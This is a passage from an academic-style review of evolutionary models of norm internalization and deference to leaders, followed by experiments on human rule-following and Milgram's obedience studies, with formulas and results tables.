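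Gintis thinks no mutation could let people recognize altruistic norms and refuse them, because costly norms are too varied. Henrich and Boyd give much the same reason. Gintis adds that a gene that made people immune to one such norm would leave them open to many others. The objection about obvious costs applies here as well.

A norm can meet the condition that s is less than γ without benefiting anyone, and Gintis accepts that people can internalize harmful norms this way. He uses competition between groups to explain why most norms are helpful. He simulated 256 groups of 100 people and gave each group a norm whose effect on the group ranged from very harmful to very helpful. The share of people who followed their group's norm rose from about 10% to more than 85%, and no group with a harmful norm survived. Teaching outside the family became stronger, with γ rising from an average of 30% to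 at least 45%. The tendency to copy more successful people fell from 25% to 9%, because it helped the individuals who did it but harmed their groups. These results held even though 5% of each group typically moved to a neighbouring group in every round and dropped their old norm.

The simulations' assumptions favored altruism in one respect. The best norms could roughly double the fitness of everyone in the group, while following them reduced a person's fitness by between 1% and 10%, and few real duties bring so much benefit for so little sacrifice.

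### Weighing payoff against principle

Gintis's people either have a norm or lack it. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, let people internalize norms to different degrees. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, rebuilt the model and extended it. In its basic form each person chooses whatever gives the highest value of

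U = (1 − a)M + a(v_C C + v_P P)

M is the material payoff. C is 1 if the person joins in the group's work and 0 if he does not, and P is 1 if he punishes those who stay away. v_C and v_P are the values the group's norm places on each act. The inherited degree of internalization, a, runs from 0 to 1.

Under this formula, a person joins in when the amount c he must give up is less than a·v_C/(1 − a). If v_C is 0.5, a person with a = 0.3 will give up as much as 0.21 to follow the norm, and one with a = 0.9 as much as 4.5. A person with a = 0 gives up nothing, and one with a = 1 follows the norm however much he must give up. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, likewise note that people may disregard their personal norms when following them requires a large sacrifice. They add that internalization can save people the effort of working out each decision.

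People in the model make choices based on U, but their number of offspring depends only on M, so selection within each group always works against internalization. Selection between groups favors it, because groups that cooperate more are more likely to survive and replace others. The population begins with almost no internalization, so the model has to explain how the trait spreads as well as how it lasts.

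In Gavrilets and Richerson's model, internalization evolved under a wide range of conditions, and people came to cooperate as if by instinct. Internalization evolved much more easily when the group's norm was to punish free riders, while a norm of only taking part had little effect. Most people usually had an intermediate degree of internalization. In some cases there were also a few "oversocialized" people, who would make extreme sacrifices for the group regardless of material loss, and a few "undersocialized" people, whom norms did not affect at all.

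A norm of punishment works better than a norm of cooperation because it changes other people's incentives. People who have internalized only a duty to work make life easier for idlers, whereas those who have internalized a duty to punish give even selfish neighbours a reason to work. Gintis argued that in his model a norm of punishment can survive where a norm of cooperation would be too great a disadvantage to those who hold it, because punishers lose little once few people offend.

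Kido and Takezawa tested the comparison in much finer detail. They simulated 500 groups of 16 people, who faced 40 rounds of collective work in each generation. Half of each group then moved elsewhere, a higher rate than anthropologists observe among hunter-gatherers. They varied the norm's values for cooperation and punishment separately from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and ran each of the 121 combinations 25 times for 30,000 generations.

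When the norm valued punishment highly enough relative to cooperation, average internalization settled between 0.2 and 0.4, more than 80% of people cooperated, and between 30% and 50% punished. Valuing cooperation strongly led to less of it. When the norm valued cooperation at 1.0 and punishment at 0.5, only about 3% of people cooperated at the end. Kido and Takezawa suggest that free riders exploit those who internalize a norm of cooperation. This could happen because, in the formula for U, the more a norm values cooperation, the less a person needs to have internalized it before he starts making sacrifices. He may therefore start while there are still too few punishers to protect him.

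In a typical successful run, with both values at 0.5, internalization grew slowly for about 1,200 generations, and then cooperation rose sharply within about 100. By then, the groups differed greatly in how much their members cooperated but very little in their genes, as theories of cultural group selection predict. In groups where more than half the members punished, nearly everyone cooperated.

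The average of 0.2 to 0.4 combines two groups. Some people, whom Kido and Takezawa call vigilantes, had strongly internalized the norm of punishment. The others cared only about their own payoff and cooperated to avoid punishment. Partial internalization can therefore mean that most people have moderate principles, as Gavrilets and Richerson usually found, or that a minority have strong principles and the rest have none. A survey average would not distinguish these cases, but in the second, the rest would have no reason to comply if the vigilantes left.

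### What conformity adds

Kido and Takezawa then gave people a second inherited trait, a preference for doing what most others in the group do. When this preference started near zero, it stayed there and changed almost nothing. It mattered only when they assumed a higher starting average, 0.3, because the preference had already evolved for other purposes. Biologists call such reuse exaptation. Feathers, for example, kept animals warm before they helped them fly.

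With this head start, cooperation evolved under many more norms. About 60% of people cooperated even when the norm placed no value on either cooperation or punishment. Where the norm valued cooperation at 1.0 and punishment at 0.5, cooperation rose from about 3% to more than 70%.

The populations ended up with either strong conformity and only about 10% of people punishing, or weak conformity and about 48% punishing. Cooperation was higher and more stable when it depended on punishment, since a group that merely copies its majority can stop cooperating after a few bad rounds. Many populations began in the conformist state and later moved to the punishing one. In one run, people cooperated out of conformity for the first 300 generations or so, and cooperation then fell to around half. By generation 2,500 it had recovered, with a strongly internalized norm of punishment and hardly any conformity.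 Conformity had created cooperative groups in which punishers could become established, and it faded once they were common.

In Henrich and Boyd's model, conformity and punishment support each other indefinitely. Kido and Takezawa found otherwise, and suggest that the difference may arise because genes and culture both evolve in their own model, so selection can remove a taste for conformity that no longer helps. Their result also depends on the assumption that each generation begins with random behaviour. When children started with their parents' behaviour instead, conformity kept groups idle and cooperation could not get started.

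Kido and Takezawa also fixed the value of each act in advance, so their model can explain why people internalize a norm of punishment, but not why a group would have that norm in the first place.

### When half of all acts go unseen

In both of these models punishers can reach every offender, so neither deals directly with behaviour that nobody observes. Odouard and colleagues built their model around that gap. The chance that others will see what a person does varies at random from round to round, and on average half of all acts go unseen. Each person knows his own chance before he acts. Those whom others catch shirking lose their share of what the group has produced. A person cooperates when

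o·B ≥ (1 − k)c

where o is his chance of being seen, B his share of the product, c the cost of cooperating and k his attachment to cooperation. A person with k = 0 merely calculates. If c is 1 and B is 2, he cooperates when his chance of being seen is at least 50%. With k = 0.5 a 25% chance is enough, and with k = 1 he cooperates even when he is certain that nobody will know.

In this model, norm internalizers are people whose k moves towards 1 when most of their group cooperates and towards 0 when most do not. They made up 2% of the population at the start and could die out. The rest either learned selfishly, moving k in whichever direction benefited them most, or did not learn at all. For comparison, Odouard and colleagues ran the same simulations with 2% unconditional cooperators in place of the internalizers. They used two versions of the model, one in which groups of fixed size fought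 each other and one in which groups spread over a landscape and competed for food.

Internalizers never became a majority. Their average share ranged from about a third to almost nothing, and they made the greatest difference when they were about 10% of the population. At middling ratios of benefit to cost, their presence usually at least doubled cooperation beyond what people did by mistake, with most of the increase coming from non-internalizers. Cooperation failed at very low ratios and succeeded at very high ones, whether or not internalizers were present.

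Odouard and colleagues traced the effect to three things. Internalizers pushed groups towards very high or very low cooperation, which probably gave competition between groups more variation to act on. They also made periods of high cooperation last longer, and in the landscape version they were often the first to start cooperating again after a long collapse. Slumps of more than 3,000 rounds made up 33% of the time populations spent in low cooperation without internalizers, compared with 3% with them.

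The rule for cooperating suggests why selfish people cooperate more when others do. When more people contribute, B rises, so anyone caught shirking loses more. If B rises from 2 to 3, a selfish person will cooperate when the chance of being seen is one in three, instead of one in two. A few people who cooperate even when unseen can therefore make it worthwhile for others to cooperate more often. But internalizers also adopt idleness when it is the custom, and in the landscape version they cooperated no more than others overall.

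### Why internalization usually stays partial

The models differ in how far internalization spreads, mainly because they differ in whether it is assumed to benefit the individual. Simon and Gintis assume that the capacity to internalize norms that harm the individual also lets people learn useful things, so everyone can end up with it if the harm is small enough. Gavrilets and Richerson, Kido and Takezawa, and Odouard and colleagues include no such benefit, and in their models the trait usually remains moderate or confined to a minority.

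Punishers stop spreading once there are enough of them to make shirking worse than complying. A selfish person then complies out of self-interest but doesn't punish others, and as a second-order free rider he does slightly better than the punishers. If punishers become too rare, shirking becomes advantageous again, and groups full of shirkers lose to other groups. In Odouard and colleagues' simulations, internalizers likewise became rarer as cooperation became more productive, because they then did more than their share of it.

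Individuals may also gain from internalizing norms because it makes them attractive partners. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* argues that when cooperation depends on sharing food, even purely calculating people do well to choose partners who find fair sharing rewarding in itself. It concedes that motives are hard to see, so people have to prove their sincerity with a sign that requires some sacrifice. The argument should also apply to a chief who needs a sentry. He would prefer a man who stays awake out of conscience, but he may not be able to tell which man that is.

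In *The whip and the Bible*, Dutta (2021) offers an economic model in which a group's most important problems determine how far its members internalize their social duty. People would then carry the same sense of duty into trivial matters, rather than internalizing each rule to the degree that suits it. A society that needs honest taxpayers and steady soldiers may therefore also have drivers who wait at empty crossings. Dutta adds that this makes laboratory behaviour hard to interpret, because people bring their level of internalization with them, while punishment can adjust to the experiment.

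The models also show that internalization needs constant renewal. In Gintis's model, teaching has to win back more people in each generation than the norm loses by putting its followers at a disadvantage. If teaching stops, the altruistic norm disappears, even though the capacity to internalize norms remains. Gavrilets (2021), in *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, similarly predicts that when a group is under an outside political, religious or cultural authority, its average behaviour and attitudes in the long run depend largely on the balance between material payoffs and the values the authority promotes.

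Most of these models concern contributing to common work or punishing those who don't, and only Simon's deals with a general readiness to accept instruction. Extending the others to obedience requires assuming that people can internalize "do what the chief says" in the same way as "do your share". That is plausible, but the harms and benefits of obeying vary with what the chief orders.

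## Models of deference to leaders and who gains from it

A chief may order his people to dig a canal one year and attack a neighbour the next, and some of his orders may benefit him at their expense. A model of obedience therefore has to include a leader with his own interests, who is absent from models of cooperation between equals. It also has to specify what the leader provides, what he takes, and what his followers can do if they dislike the terms.

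Cofnas (2018), in *Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms*, distinguishes influence, authority and force. People freely copy someone who has influence. They obey someone who has authority because they accept his right to make certain demands, and they give in to force because it leaves them no alternative. Habits of copying may explain how a family became Catholic, but once its members accept the Pope's authority, they may adopt a new doctrine because he announced it, even if few of their neighbours hold it.

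Theories of deference to leaders differ mainly over who gains from it: the follower, the group or the leader.

### Deference as payment

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in 2001 that people defer to skilled individuals in exchange for access to what they know. A young hunter learns most by staying close to the best tracker, who has little reason to tolerate him without getting something in return. So the young man carries the tracker's gear, praises him and takes his side in quarrels. Newcomers who cannot yet judge skill save time by attaching themselves to whoever already has admirers. Nobody has to threaten learners into deferring, because they end up better off when they do.

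People imitate someone with this kind of prestige, but they don't necessarily obey that person. As an example of influence, Cofnas cites men who shaved their heads because the basketball player Michael Jordan did, but Jordan could hardly have ordered them to.

Followers may also gain from a leader who gives orders and enforces them. Hooper, Kaplan and Boone (2010), in *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups*, model the leader as a supervisor. In a group of n people, each worker gives up c and produces b, which the group shares equally. A worker gains from working only if b/n is greater than c, so with b = 2 and c = 1 nobody in a group of three or more has a selfish reason to work. Members could watch and punish one another, but second-order free riders undermine this, especially in larger groups. Instead, a leader can watch everyone, giving up m per person to do so, and keep a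 fraction t of the product. The leader gains if t is greater than m/b. If t is less than 1 − c/b, the others are better off than in a group where nobody works. With b = 2, c = 1 and m = 0.05, both sides gain if the leader's share is between 2.5% and 50%.

If several people are willing to lead, they undercut one another until the leader earns no more than a follower. His share is then

t = (b − c + mn)/(b(n + 1))

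which comes to 6.8% in a group of ten followers and 4.8% in a group of twenty. Supervision gets cheaper as the group grows because more people share the leader's pay. But if followers lose something by replacing him, he can take nearly that much more from each of them. Suppose that getting rid of him would cost each of twenty followers the equivalent of 0.2 a round. He can then raise his share to almost 14.8%, which increases his income from 0.9 to 4.9 a round and reduces each follower's from 0.9 to 0.7. If nobody else can lead, he can go up to 50%, beyond which the followers would do better to disband.

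Some evidence from small societies fits this account. In northern Alaska, Inuit crews of seven to ten men hunted bowhead whales of about ten tonnes under a formal chief, who also managed the sharing of the catch. The Mackenzie Inuit hunted much smaller beluga whales from one-man kayaks, each hunter kept what he harpooned, and leaders mattered much less. War involves large groups whose members are strongly tempted to hang back, and leadership in battle is common even among foragers. Hooper and colleagues count informal war leaders in 74% of the foraging societies in a standard sample and formal ones in 7%. Among societies that practise simple farming, 35% have informal war leaders and 55% have formal ones. Hooper and colleagues warn that the conditions that make a leader useful often also make it easier for him to exploit people, so finding leaders where groups need coordination does not prove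 that followers benefit.

### Hierarchy that benefits the group

Hierarchy can also spread because groups that have it produce more or win more wars, even if some of their members do badly out of it. Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, combine competition between groups with internalization and contests over rank. In their simulations, everyone starts at rank 0 with almost no internalization. Each round, the members of a group of eight decide whether to join the common work. Each worker gives up 1 unit, and everyone gets an equal share of the product. The members then fight in pairs, and the higher-ranked fighter wins 90% of the time. The winner takes what the loser earned from the work and moves up one rank, while the loser moves down one.

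Most people then reconsider whether to work, and choose whatever gives the higher value of

U = (1 − a)F(r)M + avC

This is the earlier formula for a person whose degree of internalization is a, with F(r) included and the punishment term left out. The norm's value is now v, and F(r) rises from near 0 at very low ranks to near 1 at high ones. People at the bottom care less about their earnings because someone stronger will probably take what they earn.

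If half of each group works, one more worker adds 0.25 to everyone's share, so he loses 0.75 by working. With v = 1, someone at rank 0 will work if a is above about 0.27. The threshold is 0.42 at rank 8 and 0.013 at rank −8.

A generation lasts 40 rounds. Groups that do more work leave more successor groups. Within each group, people who earn more have more children, who inherit their parents' value of *a* with occasional mutations.

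When ranks have no limit, early winners keep winning and nobody changes places. About half the population works, nearly all of it at the bottom, and the other half takes what they produce. Internalization stays very low because the people who might benefit from it hardly ever reproduce. Lozano and colleagues think the workers act out of material interest, since they keep their earnings whenever nobody robs them. In the formula, though, rank only scales the material payoff. If working brings a material loss at the top, it also brings one at the bottom, but there the loss counts for so little that slight attachment to the norm is enough to make people work.

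When ranks are limited to between 0 and 8, internalization climbs to about 0.4, and between 70% and 90% of people work. Most people are at the top or the bottom at any moment, but they often trade places, and earnings depend little on rank. People who have internalized the norm therefore have about as many children as anyone else, and competition between groups can spread the norm. In groups of 24, rank affects earnings more, and both work and internalization decline. Lozano and colleagues point out that hierarchy reduced cooperation in an experiment with fixed ranks, which supports the idea that movement between ranks matters.

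The norm in this model is still a duty to work for the group, and winners seize goods but give no orders, so the result applies to obedience only indirectly.

### How willing followers become trapped

Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, show how leaders people follow willingly can turn into despots. Their simulated population lives on 50 patches of land, each with room for about 20 people at first. Children learn from their parents whether to accept a leader, how much of a surplus to keep if they become leader, and how much they will let a leader keep before they move away. On each patch, the leader is chosen at random from those who accept leadership.

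A group of n people produces a surplus with probability

e^(−gn)

where g measures how hard it is to coordinate large numbers. In one set of simulations g is 0.01 with a leader and 0.1 without, so a group of 20 succeeds 82% of the time with a leader and 14% of the time without. A surplus lets the land support more people. If the leader keeps half of it, a successful group of 20 gains room for 39 more. A leaderless group would gain room for 63, but it succeeds so rarely that its average gain is only about 9, compared with 32 for the group with a leader. People who accept a greedy leader therefore have more children than those who refuse, and the preference for leaders spreads without any coercion.

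This success makes it hard to return to living without a leader. Leaderless groups grow to about 40 people, while groups with leaders grow to as many as 80 and crowd out anyone who tries to live without a leader on the same land. A lone dissenter among 20 followers has about 1.2 children, so dissenters can increase, but among 80 followers he has about 0.6, and dissenters die out. When a surplus adds little to the population, hierarchy appears but does not last.

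In this model, how much a leader takes depends on how hard it is for followers to leave. A leader who keeps half the surplus of 20 people more than doubles his birth rate, and one of his children may succeed him. But if he takes more than his followers tolerate, their children move away and the smaller group produces less. When moving is safe, followers who leave readily do well, and leaders have to share. If a fifth of those who move die on the way, followers do better to tolerate more, and leaders come to keep a large part of the surplus. This tolerance is the closest thing to deference in the model. It evolves only because leaving is dangerous, and it doesn't require followers to believe that the leader deserves his share.

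Powers and Lehmann cite early states in the narrow valleys of Peru and along the Nile, where farmers had nowhere else to go, and the difficulty of forming states in the open Amazon basin. Irrigation, their main example of why people need leaders, is less convincing. Households can often build very large irrigation systems bit by bit and maintain them without central direction, according to a 1978 review by the anthropologist Timothy Earle that Hooper and colleagues discuss. Only defence, water rights and the settlement of disputes seemed to require a powerful leader. *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures* (Bryden, Silverman and Powers, 2022) presents a later model that includes groups whose leaders come and go. It also stresses the role of food storage and weapons, which let one person control large quantities of resources.

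### Rules made by those who can enforce them

A leader who can easily punish followers may not need to offer them anything. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) argue in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules* that people try to make others behave in ways that benefit them, and that rules largely reflect who has the power to do so. In Henrich and Boyd's model, any rule can last because punishers enforce it whether or not it benefits them, and all of them can punish equally easily. If enforcers instead choose rules for their own advantage, far fewer rules should last, and most of those should favour the powerful.

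Singh and colleagues find many rules that favor people in authority. An ethnographer in Madagascar listed 39 rules of household authority, most of which governed how wives and children should treat the father. One forbade bringing a case against him, whether he was right or wrong. Among the Kachin of highland Burma, villagers under a chief who was not their relative owed him a hind leg of every four-footed animal they killed, while people in villages without ranks owed their headmen nothing. But rulers may make rules that benefit everyone when their interests overlap with those of their subjects. The Inca labour draft supported the king and the priests, but it also provided public works and a postal service. The Spanish, who had less stake in the population's welfare, made communities send a seventh of their adult men to the mines.

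Imitation between groups can also spread rules that serve the people who make them. After Reconstruction, for example, states in the American South borrowed segregation laws from one another. Copying may therefore favour rules that benefit lawmakers, even when they don't benefit the population as a whole.

Cofnas adds that a decree can change a society regardless of whom people would otherwise copy. In 1492 Isabella and Ferdinand ordered the Jews of Spain to convert, leave or die, and more than two thirds of those who had not already converted became Catholic, at least in name. But decrees can look more powerful than they are. The philosopher Tim Lewens points out that sixteenth-century German princes, who had the right to impose their own religion, tended to enforce the one most of their subjects already followed.

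The majority may also be the enforcer. Cofnas argues that men in nomadic bands joined forces to suppress anyone who tried to dominate them, deliberately imposed rules for the common good, and in time became genetically adapted to accept such rules. On this view, people were ready to obey the group long before they had chiefs.

Singh and colleagues accept that people internalize some rules, but they think this often happens after enforcement. They also assume that a rule that goes against people's interests needs continued enforcement.

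### An authority in the utility function

Gavrilets modelled how an authority can change both what people do and what they think they should do. Each person chooses the level of effort x that gives the highest value of

U = M(x) − ½A₁(x − y)² − ½A₂(x − q)² − ½A₃(x − z)² − ½A₄(x − G)²

M(x) is the material payoff. The other terms are penalties for departing from what he thinks he ought to do (y), what he believes others think is right (q), what he expects others to do (z), and what the authority asks for (G). The last penalty covers both punishment and the discomfort of the authority's disapproval. Afterwards his own view of what is right changes to

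y' = y + C₁(x − y) + C₂(X − y) + C₃(G − y)

where X is what others actually did. He comes to approve of what he already does, of what others do and of what the authority asks for.

A simplified example leaves out other people and counts only punishment in the last penalty. Suppose that an effort of 1 would give a man the highest material payoff, that the authority demands 2, and that his material payoff, his conscience and the punishment all carry equal weight. If C₁ and C₃ are both 0.1, he ends up making an effort of 1.6 and believing he should make 1.8. A man with no conscience in the matter (A₁ = 0) makes an effort of 1.5, so the two would be hard to tell apart by their behavior.

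If the authority disappears, the man without a conscience cuts his effort to 1 at once. The man with a conscience cuts his to 1.4, and his remaining extra effort then halves about every 14 rounds. If the authority can no longer punish but keeps preaching, his effort settles at about 1.33.

In the full model, too, people with the same material interests end up doing what benefits them most materially once no authority influences them. Social pressure slows this change but cannot stop it, because it only pulls people towards the average and involves no conformist transmission. An authority that asks people to take less from a shared resource can also lead them to take more, because each may expect the others to comply. Gavrilets and colleagues report that the model fits the results of a long experiment on a shared resource well, both with and without messages urging restraint. They also describe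 a model by Houle and colleagues in which conformity with the state stabilizes cooperation, but conformity with peers can undermine it, because once most of the weaker factions stop cooperating, the others follow.

### When the authority weakens

All these theories predict obedience while a leader is useful and can punish. Their predictions differ once he stops providing benefits or can no longer punish.

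| Why people defer | If the benefits stop | If the leader can no longer punish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To gain access to a skilled person's knowledge | They turn to someone more useful | Nothing changes, because he never relied on threats |
| To have a supervisor (Hooper and colleagues) | They replace him or disband | Shirking and refusal to pay him spread |
| Because leaving is dangerous (Powers and Lehmann) | They stay while the alternatives are worse | They stay, because the danger of leaving remains |
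| Because obedient groups do better than others | Little changes at first, but the group loses ground to rivals over generations | It depends on whether members have internalized the duty |
| Because the powerful enforce it (Singh and colleagues) | They obey as long as he can punish | The rules change to suit whoever now has power |
| Because they have internalized it (Gavrilets) | They keep obeying while he still promotes the norm | They obey less, but do not stop at once |

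Singh and colleagues describe two cases in which elders lost power. Among the Suri of East Africa, traditional institutions decayed after younger men acquired guns and wealth. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, the rules controlling warfare broke down after youths obtained shotguns and M16 rifles in the 1990s. Both cases suggest that the elders' authority rested largely on force, although among the Suri the young men's new wealth may also have made the elders less useful to them. Enga leaders have since begun to restore order, partly through the church and the upbringing of the young, so they seem to rely on teaching as well as force.

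People may keep obeying a leader after punishment stops without having internalized deference. In Hooper and colleagues' model, people who work and pay without being forced do better than those who wait for punishment, as long as the leader punishes reliably. The group eventually consists of willing followers whom the leader never has to punish. If he lost the power to punish, they would carry on until people who shirked began to prosper and multiply. For a time, they would look just like people who believed in his right to rule. Followers who stay because leaving is dangerous could look equally loyal. A convincing test of internalization would therefore have to remove the benefits, the threat of punishment and the obstacles to leaving, make sure that people knew all three had gone, and continue long enough for habit to wear off.

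## Experiments on obedience and rule-following

The experiments in *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) came close to a convincing test of internalization. They had 14,034 participants, most of them American workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. In most sessions, participants had nothing to gain by obeying and no punishment to fear, but the sessions were too short for a habit of obedience to wear off.

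### Waiting at a pointless red light

Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. Participants started with a dollar and lost five cents every second. The instructions explained that they would earn the most by moving as fast as possible, and that they could go through the red light whenever they liked. But the instructions also included a rule to wait until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds. Participants acted alone and anonymously, and breaking the rule carried no penalty and harmed nobody.

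Most people followed the rule and waited. The rate was 70% among those who went straight from the instructions to the task, and 58% among those who first had to answer two questions about what they would earn by waiting and by going. People who waited gave up about half of what they could have earned. By comparison, people give away about 28% of a sum of money when researchers let them share it with somebody else. The two questions cleared up misunderstandings, but they also made people think about the money. Some participants may have been inclined to wait by default, but decided against it once they thought about it.

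The result does not depend on habits learned at real traffic lights. In a version with a grey waiting area and a cross in place of the light, 60% waited, and so did 60% of students in a laboratory at Nottingham. In another task, the rule was to put balls into the bucket that paid less. About 61% followed it, as did 62% of the same people a month later, and individuals tended to behave the same way both times. In the traffic-light task, people prone to shame were more likely to wait, which fits Gintis's view that shame helps enforce internalized norms.

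The supplement to *Why people follow rules* reports one exception, a 2021 sample in which only 25% of 381 participants complied. About 60% of the participants had internet addresses that suggested they were disguising their location, and 40% said they had done a similar task before. Of those who had, 15% complied, compared with 32% of the others. Gächter and colleagues consider these data unreliable, with good reason, though it is also possible that people wait less once they have learned that nothing happens if they don't. Compliance did not decline in this way within a single session. Among people who answered the questions about money and then did the task three times alone, it went from 50% to 63% to 59%.

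### Who waits whatever others do

To separate respect for the rule from expectations about other people, Gächter and colleagues asked a new group what they would do in five situations, ranging from one where no more than 20% of other participants followed the rule to one where more than 80% did. Each person's pay depended on their answer for the situation that matched the result of an earlier experiment. A second group answered similar questions about how many others disapproved of breaking the rule.

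| Response | As more others comply | As more others disapprove of violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows the rule | 20% | 19% |
| Never follows it | 34% | 29% |
| Follows it once enough others comply or disapprove | 31% | 30% |
| No consistent pattern | 15% | 22% |

When Gächter and colleagues combined these answers with those from a later repetition, between a fifth and a quarter of people followed the rule regardless of what others did or thought. These people are the most likely to have internalized the rule. Since 58% of participants complied in the task itself, unconditional followers could account for about two fifths of all compliance. The rest seems to depend on what people expect others to do or approve of. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants, but it is consistent with the models in which internalization stays partial.

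Even a pointless rule creates expectations about what others will do and what they will consider appropriate. About 90% of people who read about a task with such a rule, but did not do the task, thought that most others would consider it inappropriate to break the rule. Their median guess was that 60% would follow it, which was close to the actual rate.

Some participants may have always followed the rule because they wanted to do what the researchers asked, so consistent compliance does not prove internalization. Gächter and colleagues accept that experimenter demand partly explains their result, but reply that all rules impose demands. That reply is reasonable for a study of obedience, but it leaves open whether participants respected the rule itself or the people who stated it.

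### Violation spreads more easily than compliance

In the next experiment, participants first did the task alone and then repeated it while watching the recorded movements of one to six earlier participants. With nobody to watch, 77% waited at the red light the second time. The rate was barely higher when everyone on the screen waited. A single violator in a group of two or more reduced it by about eight percentage points. When all six went through the red light, 55% still waited.

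Compliance was already common, so it had less room to rise than to fall, but this explains only part of the difference between the effects of compliant peers and violators. The highest rate in any group was 81%, so compliant peers changed the behavior of at most about a sixth of those who would otherwise have broken the rule. Six violators changed the behavior of more than a quarter of those who would otherwise have followed it. People may also already expect others to comply, in which case seeing others wait tells them little new. When participants had to imagine that more than 80% of others followed the rule, 56% said they would follow it too, about the same rate as among people who did the task alone after answering the questions about money.

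Seeing violations also had a lasting effect. When participants did the task a third time, alone again, those who had seen only violators were about 12 percentage points more likely to break the rule than those who had seen none. In a separate group, watching others break the rule made breaking it seem less improper, but did not make following it seem any less proper.

These results are hard to reconcile with theories that rely on conformist transmission to protect costly norms. Under conformist transmission, one violator among five people who wait should have almost no influence, but he had more than a third of the effect of six violators. Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which a group of actors gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, also found less conformity than these theories require. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, points out that about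 68% of participants' answers were still independent of the majority.

When nearly everyone else broke the rule, 28.5% of people said they would follow it, compared with 56% when nearly everyone else followed it. If compliance rises in a straight line between these two points, a group whose members kept adjusting to one another would settle at about 38% compliance. The experiment with visible peers suggests a weaker response to others, and the same calculation gives about three quarters. The group does not move to either of the two extremes that the threshold model predicts in either case, because some people comply whatever others do and some never comply.

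The calculation may be too optimistic, because participants made only one decision while watching others, and violations gradually make a rule seem less binding. Gächter and colleagues note that experiments on donations and shared funds suggest people may comply less when they can observe one another. On the other hand, their participants could not punish violators, and in most of the models punishment keeps a norm common.

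### Adding a victim and a penalty

Most real rules protect somebody, and many carry penalties. Gächter and colleagues added these two features, one at a time, in experiments where everyone first answered the questions about money. With neither feature, 55% of participants followed the rule and waited. When breaking the rule also cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, 61% waited. When violators had a 10% chance of losing all their earnings, 62% waited, and when the chance was 90%, 78% did.

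People earned about 85 cents by breaking the rule and 35 cents by following it. With a 10% risk of being penalized, breaking it still paid about 77 cents on average, so somebody who cared only about money would still have broken it. With a 90% risk, breaking it paid less than 9 cents, so following the rule became the more profitable choice. Yet the 90% risk raised compliance by only 16 points, because most people had been complying anyway. The results resemble Henrich and Boyd's example of American taxpayers.

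The donation and the penalties also increased the share of people who said they would comply whatever others did, from about 26% to 57%. With a strong penalty, though, this answer no longer indicates internalization, since a selfish person would give it too.

### Obeying an order to hurt someone

Obeying the red light lost participants money but harmed nobody. In the experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in 1961 and 1962, participants lost no money by disobeying, but they believed obeying hurt another man. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited 40 men for what he described as a study of memory and told them they could keep their $4.50 payment whatever happened. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher". The "learner", an actor, sat strapped to a chair in the next room. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to give him a shock 15 volts stronger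 than the last, using a fake shock machine with 30 switches that went up to 450 volts.

At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave up to four replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." He ended the session only if the teacher still refused after the fourth. Fourteen psychology students had predicted that between 0 and 3% of people would continue to the highest voltage, but 26 of the 40 men did, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter, so they do not seem to have been indifferent to what they were doing.

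Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment in all, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combines the results. In the 21 versions where obeying meant going up to 450 volts, 43.6% of the 740 participants obeyed, though the rate varied greatly between versions.

| Situation | Went to 450 volts |
| --- | --- |
| Another person presses the switch and the participant only reads out the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
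| Two other teachers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| The participants are women | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Baseline: the learner is in another room and protests aloud | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| The experimenter leaves and can only be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
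| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The participant chooses the voltage himself | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Small differences between these figures mean little, since two versions that differed only in the actors produced obedience rates of 65% and 50%. But some of the gaps are far too large to explain this way. Hardly anyone gave the strongest shocks when free to choose the shock level, so the participants were not using the experiment as an excuse for cruelty. In another version, the learner asked to go on but the experimenter said to stop, and all 20 participants stopped.

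In Milgram's experiments, defiant peers influenced participants more than peers who urged obedience. Obedience fell from 62.5% to 10% when two fellow teachers refused to continue, but rose only to 72.5% when two urged the participant on. When Haslam and colleagues analysed all versions of the experiment together, they found a reliable effect of pressure to disobey but not of pressure to obey.

The most important figure for theories of internalized deference may be the 22.5% of participants in Milgram's experiments who obeyed after the experimenter had left the room. That rate was nearly two thirds lower than in the baseline version, where he stayed. People who follow a harmless rule in private may still need supervision before they will carry out an order that troubles their conscience.

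Ethical rules no longer allow Milgram's full procedure, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped at 150 volts, where participants first heard the learner protest. Of Milgram's participants who went past that point, 79% had continued to the end, so willingness to go past it is a fair guide to whether someone would finish. Burger tested 70 adults and found obedience rates only slightly lower than Milgram's.

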